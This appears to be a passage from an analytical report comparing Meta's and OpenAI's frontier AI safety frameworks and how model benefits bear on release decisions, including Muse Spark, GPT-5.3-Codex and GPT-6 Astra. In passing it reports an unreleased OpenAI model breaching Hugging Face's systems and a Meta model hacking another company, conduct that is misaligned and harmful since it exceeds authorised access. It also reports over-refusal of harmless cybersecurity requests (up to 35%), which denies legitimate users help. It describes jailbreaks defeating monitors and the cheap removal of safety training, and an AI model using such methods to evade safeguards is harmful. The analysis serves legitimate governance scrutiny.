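The replacement, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is version 2 and dates from 7 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published a day later, calls the framework significantly updated and more rigorous.

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
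| Response to high | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Response to critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| "Net new" | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |
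| Cyber 2 | Attackers exploit flaws before defenders can patch them | Attackers exploit flaws and cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Domains | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, with loss of control added |
| Risks and benefits below critical | Meta will take both into account | Deleted |
| Benefits assessment | Section 4.3 | Section 4.3, nearly unchanged |

A model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it. This is a lower bar than uniquely enabling the outcome, so Meta should find more models dangerous. But Meta has also dropped the labels "stop" and "do not release". Dropping them matters less than it seems to, because Meta had always planned to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate, presumably so that it could release the model.

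Version 2 sets a fairly clear limit on residual risk. Meta may not release a model rated above moderate risk until safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower, and it makes no exception for models that would do a lot of good. Version 2 also has no clause like Google DeepMind's on the benefits of open weights.

Other companies' models matter less in the 2026 framework than in the 2025 one. Under the 2025 definition, Meta could have argued that its model didn't uniquely enable an attack because attackers could use another company's model. Under the 2026 definition, a model can be a material factor even when an alternative exists. The "net new" baseline also leaves out general-purpose AI, so new releases by other companies no longer remove outcomes from the list.

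Cyber 2 also no longer requires that attackers exploit flaws before defenders can patch them, or that the target software follow best practices. In Cyber 1, Meta replaced a fully patched corporate network with one whose security is typical of its kind, so a water utility with the usual poor security would now count. Meta's example of a result that makes a model high risk is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. A model's usefulness to defenders can't change the result of that test. Defence still has some influence on the outcomes themselves, since an outcome must be immediate or lack a feasible remedy, and fast patching could prevent the casualties that Cyber 2 now mentions.

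The Center for AI Policy criticised the 2025 framework for dealing only with misuse at a time when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend. Version 2 addresses that criticism by also covering loss of control, meaning failures in people's ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

### What remains of the weighing

Meta doesn't list the removal of the weighing sentence in its change log. It also removed the neighbouring remark about not "unduly hindering innovation". Section 4.3 is almost unchanged apart from losing the word "tremendous" before "potential", and Meta still concludes there that it should consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy advanced AI. In 2025 Meta restricted this to models below the critical risk threshold, but the 2026 framework has no such restriction.

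Meta might also be able to consider benefits under a note in the table of thresholds, which allows it to weigh "additional factors beyond those covered in this Framework" in final deployment decisions. The note is in the row for models rated moderate or lower. Meta may have meant privacy or content rules, but the wording could equally cover commercial value.

Neither passage is specific enough to override the rule for high models. The rule for critical models is easier to override because Meta words it in two ways. In the table, Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but in the text below, it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. An executive who relied on the table could use section 4.3 to argue that a very beneficial model makes a larger risk acceptable. Meta could prevent this by using the stricter wording in both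 places.

At the planning stage, Meta outlines a model's anticipated benefits along with its expected capabilities, deployment and computing needs. Version 1.1 included a similar step. In both versions, Meta uses the outline to find comparable models, which help it anticipate risks and decide what to test. This would be a good time to record an honest estimate of benefits, because nobody yet knows whether Meta will need them to justify the launch. But Meta doesn't commit to publishing the estimate or revisiting it before release.

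Defensive use now has its own subsection. When a model reaches the operational threshold for cyber capabilities, Meta will "rigorously study" the effect on attackers and defenders, taking account of their motivation, funding and skill. It will consider ways to give defenders better access than everyone else, for example through its existing programme for software providers, open-source projects and security services. It also intends to block fewer legitimate requests and to offer some sensitive capabilities to trusted customers.

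Defensive use fits better here than in the definition of a threshold, because Ferret would need extra safeguards regardless, and its value to defenders would be a reason for trusted access. Meta doesn't say what would follow from the study, so it would have no stated duty to act on or disclose a finding that attackers gain more than defenders.

For biology, Meta sees potential benefits in letting trusted researchers use a model with reduced safeguards, but so far it treats this as a research area. The public product has to meet separate criteria. For example, Meta requires refusals or safe answers to at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, a test built on information that could help someone develop biological weapons, and to at least 40% when the tester uses typical methods of getting around the safeguards. A model's value to science doesn't lower these thresholds, so they limit how much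 unsafe behavior its benefits can excuse. The second threshold is weak, however, because a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of those requests and still pass.

### Preparedness reports and the closed Muse models

Version 2 also introduced preparedness reports, which Meta promises to publish for each frontier model release, closed or open. A report must cover the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and rationale for the deployment decision in each risk domain. It should include results for comparable models and any known problems with the testing. Meta says it will explain any redactions as far as it safely can. Reports do not have to cover benefits. Meta could include them in the rationale, but its rules also allow it to leave out a benefit that changed its decision.

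This matters more because few people make the decision. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's threshold, and either can then approve its deployment.

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta assessed its new flagship model as likely to pose high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. With safeguards, it judged the residual risk to be moderate or lower, and it "therefore" released the model in its assistant, Meta AI. The deployed system refused 98% of the BioTIER requests. Meta bases its argument for the launch entirely on residual risk and doesn't offer any benefit as a reason to accept more of it.

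Meta announced the new framework and the Muse Spark report in the same post, so it already had a model that it considered high risk when it replaced the label "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The timing was convenient for Meta, though the old rules might also have allowed the launch if Meta had argued that its safeguards reduced the model's risk to moderate.

The report does contain evidence about lost benefits. On its own, Muse Spark refused 11% of harmless cybersecurity questions in chat. Inside Meta AI, which adds further defences, the default mode refused 30% of such questions and 35% of harmless requests to carry out cybersecurity tasks as an agent. Yet Meta had rated the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower, mainly because of its weak attacking skills. Meta didn't compare the lost benefits with the risk the refusals prevented, so the report doesn't show whether the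 refusals were justified.

Meta kept the same risk thresholds for a version designed for longer reasoning, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. For the next full release, Meta could no longer rule out that the model posed a high cyber risk without safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026). The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had risen from 65% to 93%. Meta released it to outside developers as well as in Meta AI, again because safeguards had reduced the residual risk to moderate or lower.

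Meta had promised to study how models at that level affect attackers and defenders. The cyber chapter of the report has sections on hacking tests, social engineering, insecure code, misuse and false refusals, but none comparing those effects. Meta may have done the study and kept it internal, which its framework would allow.

Meta reported that false refusals of harmless cyber questions had fallen to about 6%. It also credited the model with "considerably greater helpfulness" because, in tests of misuse by agents, the model refused fewer harmless tasks than rivals such as GPT-5.5 while remaining fairly robust. Meta measured this benefit but did not use it to excuse any risk.

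In September 2026, Zuckerberg described a delay to a Muse launch. Version 2 of the framework requires a delay whenever the safeguards for a model rated high risk aren't ready, however much good the model would do in the meantime.

### Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called Meta's retreat from open weights a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on its earlier Llama models.

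Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model trained on the outputs of Muse Spark. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that people can run Glimmer on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for lower costs and for privacy, since users' documents can stay on their own machines.

These benefits are real and fairly easy to check, but Meta may never have had to weigh them. It applies version 2 to models that are likely to be either at least as advanced as one it has already found dangerous or more capable in a relevant field than its existing models, and to models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. A small model derived from Muse Spark could well meet none of these criteria. If so, Meta could release it without a preparedness report.

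Muse Spark Open is a harder case. Meta published its weights on 15 October, CNA reported in *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The model has 816 billion parameters, far more than Glimmer, but can still run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it further safety training for use outside the company's own controls, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

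Before safeguards, the previous version, 1.1, reached the high level for chemical and biological risk, and possibly for cyber risk too. Several of the safeguards that lowered it to moderate, such as monitoring for persistent misuse, work only while Meta runs the model. In its report on the original Muse Spark, Meta left out attackers who retrain a model to remove its refusals, because it assumed users could not access the weights.

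Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* had already made this objection about the Llama models. It cited a study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for $200.

Version 2's written rules address the objection. Before an open release, Meta must consider adversaries who can retrain the model, and it must try to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities by training it on dangerous subjects. The residual risk must still be moderate or lower. Under these rules, Meta therefore needs evidence of how Muse Spark Open behaves after a determined attempt to remove its extra safety training, and the model's benefits can't substitute for that evidence.

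### The case for openness

In its framework, Meta argues that outsiders can inspect open models, which helps people understand them and improves the evaluation of risks. Unusually, this benefit bears directly on safety, and it would also make Meta's own claims easier to check. In version 1.1, Meta added that it intended to keep releasing models openly, but it removed that sentence in version 2.

Zuckerberg makes a much broader argument in public. In 2024 he wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future (Fortune, 2025). In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied Glimmer, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, open models serve this plan by empowering people and preventing a centralisation that he thinks could harm both safety and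 the economy. He also wants the best open models to be American, and asked the US government to remove obstacles to them.

The technology newsletter Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company.

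The balance-of-power argument is stronger for some of Meta's risk domains than for others. In cybersecurity, defenders with a copy of the model can find and repair flaws, so wide distribution may offset part of the harm. But other people's access to the same model doesn't stop a small group from releasing a pathogen. And if a model evades human control, distributing more copies is unlikely to restore that control.

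As a benefit clause, the argument would also have no upper limit, because the more powerful a model is, the more dangerous it would be for one company to keep it, and so the stronger the case for giving it to everyone. Meta doesn't follow the reasoning that far, and has kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open, proprietary. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta recognises security as a reason in its framework. Performance has no role in the framework's thresholds, though it could easily be one of the "additional factors" that Meta allows itself to consider.

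## OpenAI: what the Preparedness Framework lets a release decision consider

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens by naming a benefit alongside each of the three risks it covers. Biological and chemical capabilities can lead to cures as well as weapons. Cyber capabilities can protect vulnerable systems as well as attack them. AI that speeds up AI research can bring helpful capabilities sooner, but could also make AI harder for people to control.

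None of these benefits reappears in the rules for deciding whether OpenAI may release a model. Meta deleted the clause that used its assessment of benefits but kept the section on assessing them. OpenAI's framework has neither such a clause nor such a section. A benefit can therefore influence an OpenAI release only through a judgement about something other than benefits, and version 2 calls for several such judgements.

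### Thresholds and the balance between attack and defence

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The route to that harm must be plausible, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. As in Meta's 2025 framework, on which OpenAI partly based these criteria, the harm must also be "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI judges "net new" against what people could do without frontier AI, for example with the tools of 2021. A rival's new model therefore can't remove a danger from OpenAI's list, though it could have removed one from Meta's at the time.

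A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a meaningful, unprecedented kind of risk. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Ferret, the invented flaw-finding model, would do this no matter who used it. The threshold depends on what the model can do, so Ferret's rating doesn't drop if the water utilities patch their systems.

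Defensive benefits might still affect the choice of safeguards. OpenAI says High cyber models "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance", which is a concern about the net effect on attackers and defenders. Someone at OpenAI could accept that Ferret is High but argue that light safeguards are enough because defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Version 2 allows this argument because the people who judge the safeguards must consider the severe harm that the model could cause. They would need evidence about how quickly defenders patch, and OpenAI doesn't require anyone to collect it.

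OpenAI's safeguard guidelines for High cyber models also include a duty to contribute to better cyberdefence tools and policies. The duty is sensible, but listing it there makes it easy to mistake for a safeguard, which would make Ferret harder to misuse. Giving hospitals free access does nothing to stop the gang from misusing it. OpenAI blurred this distinction in September 2026 when, discussing Astra's safeguards, it called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach".

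### What counts as sufficient

OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified them.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, judges whether safeguards meet this standard. It considers the model's capabilities, the severe harm they could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and the baseline risk from comparable models other companies have deployed. OpenAI says the group decides "based on" these considerations, so on a strict reading benefits don't count, whereas Google DeepMind's list is open-ended.

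*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, calls the standard of "sufficiently" minimising risk "super vague". It points out that this would be the right rule for any dangerous capability, so the rule doesn't specify how much assurance OpenAI needs. OpenAI had presented the standard as a strength of the update, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize' those risks in practice".

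OpenAI's claim has some support, because an appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them. For instance, OpenAI might offer rewards to people who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's refusals. But OpenAI warns that the examples are not a definitive list, and it doesn't set a pass mark for any of the tests, so the critique is right on the question of how much assurance is enough.

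Without a pass mark, a benefit can influence the judgement even if nobody mentions it. A reviewer who admires Ferret might think a filter that stops 85% of attackers is sufficient for a tool that protects hospitals, but not for one that writes advertisements. The reviewer might not notice the difference in standards, and the written record would contain only a finding about the filter.

OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", as long as they still mitigate the risk. But mitigating a risk can mean reducing it only slightly, so OpenAI would have done better to repeat its own standard here.

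### Who accepts the remaining risk

The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. Leadership, which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision.

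OpenAI lists what its advisers should consider but not what the chief executive may consider when accepting a residual risk. The chief executive could consider the hospitals, the company's revenue, or a competitor's launch the following week. The risk must still be sufficiently minimised, but the chief executive, who has the strongest reason to launch, can overrule the advisers on whether the safeguards achieve this. The critique predicts that OpenAI will do "whatever leadership wants" and that the group or the board is unlikely to object successfully.

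OpenAI's disclosure rules offer some protection. For major deployments, it promises to publish its reasoning and any other context about the model's development or capabilities that was decisive. If Ferret's value to defenders was decisive, an honest account would have to include it. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes, and outsiders can't easily tell when a reason is missing. Employees can learn more, since they can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations on capabilities and safeguards.

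### Trust in the user as a safeguard

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that a model won't lead to severe harm by malicious users: malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI calls the third trust-based access. One strong argument is enough for each plausible route to harm, so OpenAI could in principle give selected users a version of Ferret that never refuses.

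Trust-based access doesn't count benefits, since OpenAI needs to show only that the users won't cause severe harm. Still, benefits are likely to influence who gets access. A hospital's security team has an obvious good use for Ferret, which is some evidence that the team won't attack anyone. But a user with a good use for the model can still be a risk. The hospital may have weak passwords, and a criminal who takes over its account will get its permissions.

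OpenAI can establish trust by checking identities, relying on existing customer relationships, or widening access in stages. It can also vary what each user gets, for example whether they can access the weights. OpenAI lists several kinds of test for refusals and monitoring, including attempts by hired attackers to defeat them, but for trust-based access it lists only gradual deployment with careful monitoring for abuse. This could reveal a dishonest user only after OpenAI had granted access, which would be too late if that user had received the weights.

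### The competitor clause

Version 2 explicitly allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in one situation: when another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting the safeguards it requires for that kind of risk, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

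This is a marginal-risk rule because it doesn't depend on the model's benefits. OpenAI could use the clause if a rival sold an unfiltered equivalent of Ferret, even if no defender ever used Ferret. If no rival had anything like Ferret, OpenAI couldn't use the clause, even if Ferret could protect every hospital in the country.

The conditions are stricter than those Google DeepMind attaches to its own comparisons with rivals, and outsiders would know from the public acknowledgement when to start asking questions. But the requirement to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's can be very weak. If the rival has published its weights with no safeguards, just asking users to log in would be more protective. The main limit is then the judgement that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and several companies could each make that judgement about their own small addition to the risk.

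The trigger is also too broad, because it includes a model that a rival has developed but not released. The gang can't use such a model unless somebody steals it, so its existence hardly changes what Ferret would add.

OpenAI may not need the clause to release Ferret with a weaker filter. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so it could decide that Ferret's filter is good enough partly because a rival's is worse. OpenAI would then not have formally adjusted any requirement, and so would not have to acknowledge an adjustment. It could fix this by applying the clause's conditions whenever a rival's model affects the group's conclusion.

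*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is generally favourable to the clause. It expresses doubt that OpenAI will keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but argues that a public promise to do so is better than none. It also suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. That would be useful only if OpenAI uses the clause instead of the quieter route.

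### What changed from the first version

OpenAI adopted its first framework, a beta version, on 18 December 2023. AGORA's short summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, describes a system in which a model's risk level limited its deployment or development. The summary doesn't mention weighing benefits.

Under the first version, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests after adding safeguards to see how far the risk had fallen. A test score leaves less room for discretion than a judgement that safeguards are sufficient. But the method was unreliable, because a model that refuses a tester's direct question will look safe even if an attacker can get the answer with a jailbreak. OpenAI called the method "flawed" when replacing it in version 2. Under version 2, OpenAI examines each safeguard separately, which should produce better evidence. But OpenAI then has several kinds of evidence to combine,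 which leaves more room for a benefit to affect the result.

According to the critique, the 2023 version committed OpenAI to having qualified third parties audit its evaluations, and OpenAI ignored that commitment. Under version 2, OpenAI uses outside evaluators only when it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable ones are available. The critique calls this "weaker but more honest".

OpenAI also added the competitor clause in version 2. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and downgraded nuclear and radiological risks to a research category, for which it hasn't set High or Critical thresholds.

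### GPT-5.3-Codex: rating the model

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but couldn't rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded in a post on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

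OpenAI based the rating on tests of the model's attacking skill. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds for hacking competitions, for consistently exploiting flaws in web applications, and for carrying out complete operations in simulated networks. It succeeded in 12 of the 15 network scenarios, while the previous Codex model succeeded in 8.

OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating. It considered good results on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, and the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a well-protected target. The model also solved none of the multi-stage operations that the security lab Irregular tested it on under realistic constraints. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway. It didn't count the model's value to defenders as a reason for a lower rating, which is how a capability threshold should work.

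### GPT-5.3-Codex: the arguments about defenders

The system card discusses defensive use when it covers safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), an announcement published the same day, gives defensive use more prominence. Their arguments differ somewhat.

| Argument | System card | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders and attackers use the same techniques | The techniques should be easier to use for defence than for attack | Restrictions create friction for good-faith work, so OpenAI should reduce it |
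| Similar capabilities will soon spread widely | Helping defenders will be central in the medium term | Defenders should get OpenAI's best models first |
| The world should adopt these capabilities quickly | Not used | A reason to expand access |
| Testers found new flaws with the model | Evidence for the strategy of helping defenders | Not used |
| Value to defenders justifies the remaining risk | Not used | Not used |

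OpenAI used the prediction that other companies' models will soon have similar capabilities as an argument for giving defenders a head start. It didn't invoke the competitor clause, which rests on similar reasoning, and a prediction wouldn't satisfy that clause because OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already acted. Arguing for a head start is a better use of the prediction, because if attackers will have similar tools in a year, defenders can gain most in the months before then.

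There was little evidence that defenders benefit. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find new bugs in open- and closed-source software, and OpenAI said those bugs would be responsibly disclosed. This shows that the model can find flaws, which is useful to attackers too. OpenAI didn't report how many of the bugs were fixed.

OpenAI argued that its safeguards were sufficient because universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, would be hard to discover. It also expected to detect people who used one and to repair known weaknesses quickly. It didn't mention defenders in this explanation.

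The test results make that judgement look less secure. Hired testers submitted 21 universal jailbreaks against the system that monitors conversations; 6 worked completely and 14 worked partly. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its hired testers had found were no reason to delay the launch, because of the nature of those jailbreaks and OpenAI's other safeguards.

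That decision may have been reasonable, because the hired testers had attacked only one layer of protection and used earlier models to do it. But "sufficiently minimize" has no defined threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted the same results for a model with no defensive use.

### How defensive use shaped the safeguards

Benefits probably had more influence on the design of the safeguards. OpenAI gave logged-in users access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default, subject to monitoring. Users had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme only if they frequently used functions that carried a high risk of misuse. OpenAI could have required everyone to verify their identity first, but that would have burdened many honest programmers. In its announcement, OpenAI described the programme as a way to reduce friction for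 defenders.

Waiting for frequent use makes some sense under OpenAI's threat model, in which severe harm comes from sustained campaigns rather than single requests. But an attacker could divide a campaign among many accounts. OpenAI lists related residual risks, such as attackers breaking a campaign into harmless-looking steps and banned users returning under new identities.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for the monitoring system, setting it to catch as much dangerous activity as possible and accepting that it would also block harmless work. In a deliberately difficult test, the system caught 89% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24% of those it flagged were high-risk or harmful. OpenAI sends high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*. The company expected this to affect very little traffic overall, but it could affect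 security engineers heavily.

In one place, OpenAI directly compares a loss of safety with a gain in usefulness. It reported that GPT-5.3-Codex followed the company's cyber policy slightly less reliably than GPT-5.2-Thinking but was more helpful with legitimate work. OpenAI didn't claim that the gain justified the loss, and the framework doesn't specify how much reliability it would allow the company to give up in such a trade.

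### A disputed rule on internal use

The launch also exposed an ambiguity in version 2. OpenAI's table of thresholds requires High cyber models to have safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from acting harmfully on its own, before large-scale internal deployment. In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the requirement to apply only when a model could also carry out long sequences of actions without human direction.

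The critique of version 2 had already said that the rule might depend on such autonomy and that the text was unclear. OpenAI promised to clarify it in future versions. OpenAI's interpretation is plausible, because the table mentions autonomy when describing the risk. It was also convenient, because OpenAI had no robust tests for that kind of autonomy and admitted that its internal monitoring would not have met the requirement. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the necessary autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying it had ruled this out.

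### More capable models for trusted users

OpenAI has since expanded trust-based access by adding more tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. It gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained for additional cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) summarises the principle as giving defenders broad access, which increases with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

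Training a special model goes further than removing refusals from an ordinary one, because it creates a more dangerous tool. OpenAI made the tool to help defenders, but the framework requires the company to show only that the tool's users won't cause severe harm. This can work well if OpenAI judges the users separately from the value of their work.

In November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. This is much better evidence of defensive value than OpenAI offered for GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outside organisation had rated the flaws and started to fix them.

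The results for Linux, an operating system used on many servers, are harder to interpret. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company had disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers and proposed patches. Volunteers and companies still have to review and install those patches. Until they do, each exploit would be useful to anyone who obtained it.

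### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would bring its monitoring, alignment and security measures together across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to better reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they operate in.

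OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve and denied that they were simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also spoke of the need to prepare for similar developments outside the company. OpenAI's August post doesn't address the competitor clause, the meaning of "sufficiently minimize", or whether benefits should count.

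OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by mid-November, although it wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal duties, OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks.

The August post suggests two ways benefits may affect development under the new rules. OpenAI had paused many Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements, and it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. It used the value of the work to decide what to move first, without lowering the security requirement. This is a good use of a benefit, and OpenAI could easily write it into the new framework.

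OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". If the company comes to depend on a powerful model to protect its research systems, it will have a defensive reason to keep that model running even when its behaviour is in doubt. The new framework would need to specify how much risk OpenAI will accept from that model in return for its protection. Another August post argues that advanced models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, but doesn't address this problem.

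Outsiders may be able to learn more about the safeguards than they could in February. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These evaluators may be able to establish how often the safeguards fail, but they will need OpenAI to define "sufficiently" before they can judge whether that is too often.

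## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model at OpenAI's Critical cyber level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model for which OpenAI had to decide what "sufficiently minimize" means at the Critical level. OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, and released it less than four weeks later. OpenAI often mentioned defenders, mostly when explaining who would get Astra's strongest cyber capabilities, but it justified the release by the safeguards.

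### From suspicion to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What version 2 of its framework asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical, and a halt to development at Critical until a safeguard standard exists |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and said it would revise the framework | A revised framework before any model reached Critical (an expectation, not a commitment) |
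| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient | The same safeguards, and a halt if no Critical standard existed |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment, and published reasons for the decision |

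OpenAI moved quickly at first. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explains that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI also began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent.

The framework seems to require more than a partial pause, since its rule for Critical cyber models is to "halt further development" until a safeguard standard exists. OpenAI could argue that the rule didn't apply yet because it had found only that Astra might be Critical. It could also argue that the stricter controls were the Critical standard, so only work that fell short of them had to stop.

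The first defence is weak, since in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. The second is plausible, but none of OpenAI's four announcements about Astra mentions the halt rule, so outsiders can't tell how the company interpreted it.

By 18 August, OpenAI had defined stronger requirements for isolating its research from the internet and from its other systems. If its monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The 30-minute rule is fairly concrete, and more rules like it would be useful in the framework. However, it governs OpenAI's own research, so it doesn't settle when Astra is safe enough to release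 to the public.

On 1 September, OpenAI published the closest thing to a standard for releasing a model at the Critical level. Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out attacks on such systems from start to finish. They also had to detect and contain harmful actions that Astra took on its own. OpenAI stated these as goals, without specifying how often a safeguard could fail or which tests it had to pass. It first made the goals public on the day it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

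The framework still had no Critical standard when OpenAI released Astra. Its appendix on safeguards gives examples only for High models, and OpenAI hadn't published the revision. A standard may exist internally, since the halt rule requires OpenAI to specify one but not to publish it. In its chapter on safeguards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company built and how it tested it, but gives no Critical standard for judging the results.

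OpenAI was more cautious about the rating. The Critical threshold requires success against well-protected targets. Irregular, the security lab that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a High rating, but it chose Critical because its own experts had watched Astra find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. It didn't argue that defenders' gains made the model less dangerous.

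### Who got which version

The public version of Astra helps with secure code review and patching but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Security engineers use such exploits to prove that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give fuller capabilities to a small group of testers, whom it declined to name. OpenAI would then widen access through Daybreak, the current name for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

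OpenAI introduced Daybreak's two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), three days after the first Astra warning. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for cybersecurity, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

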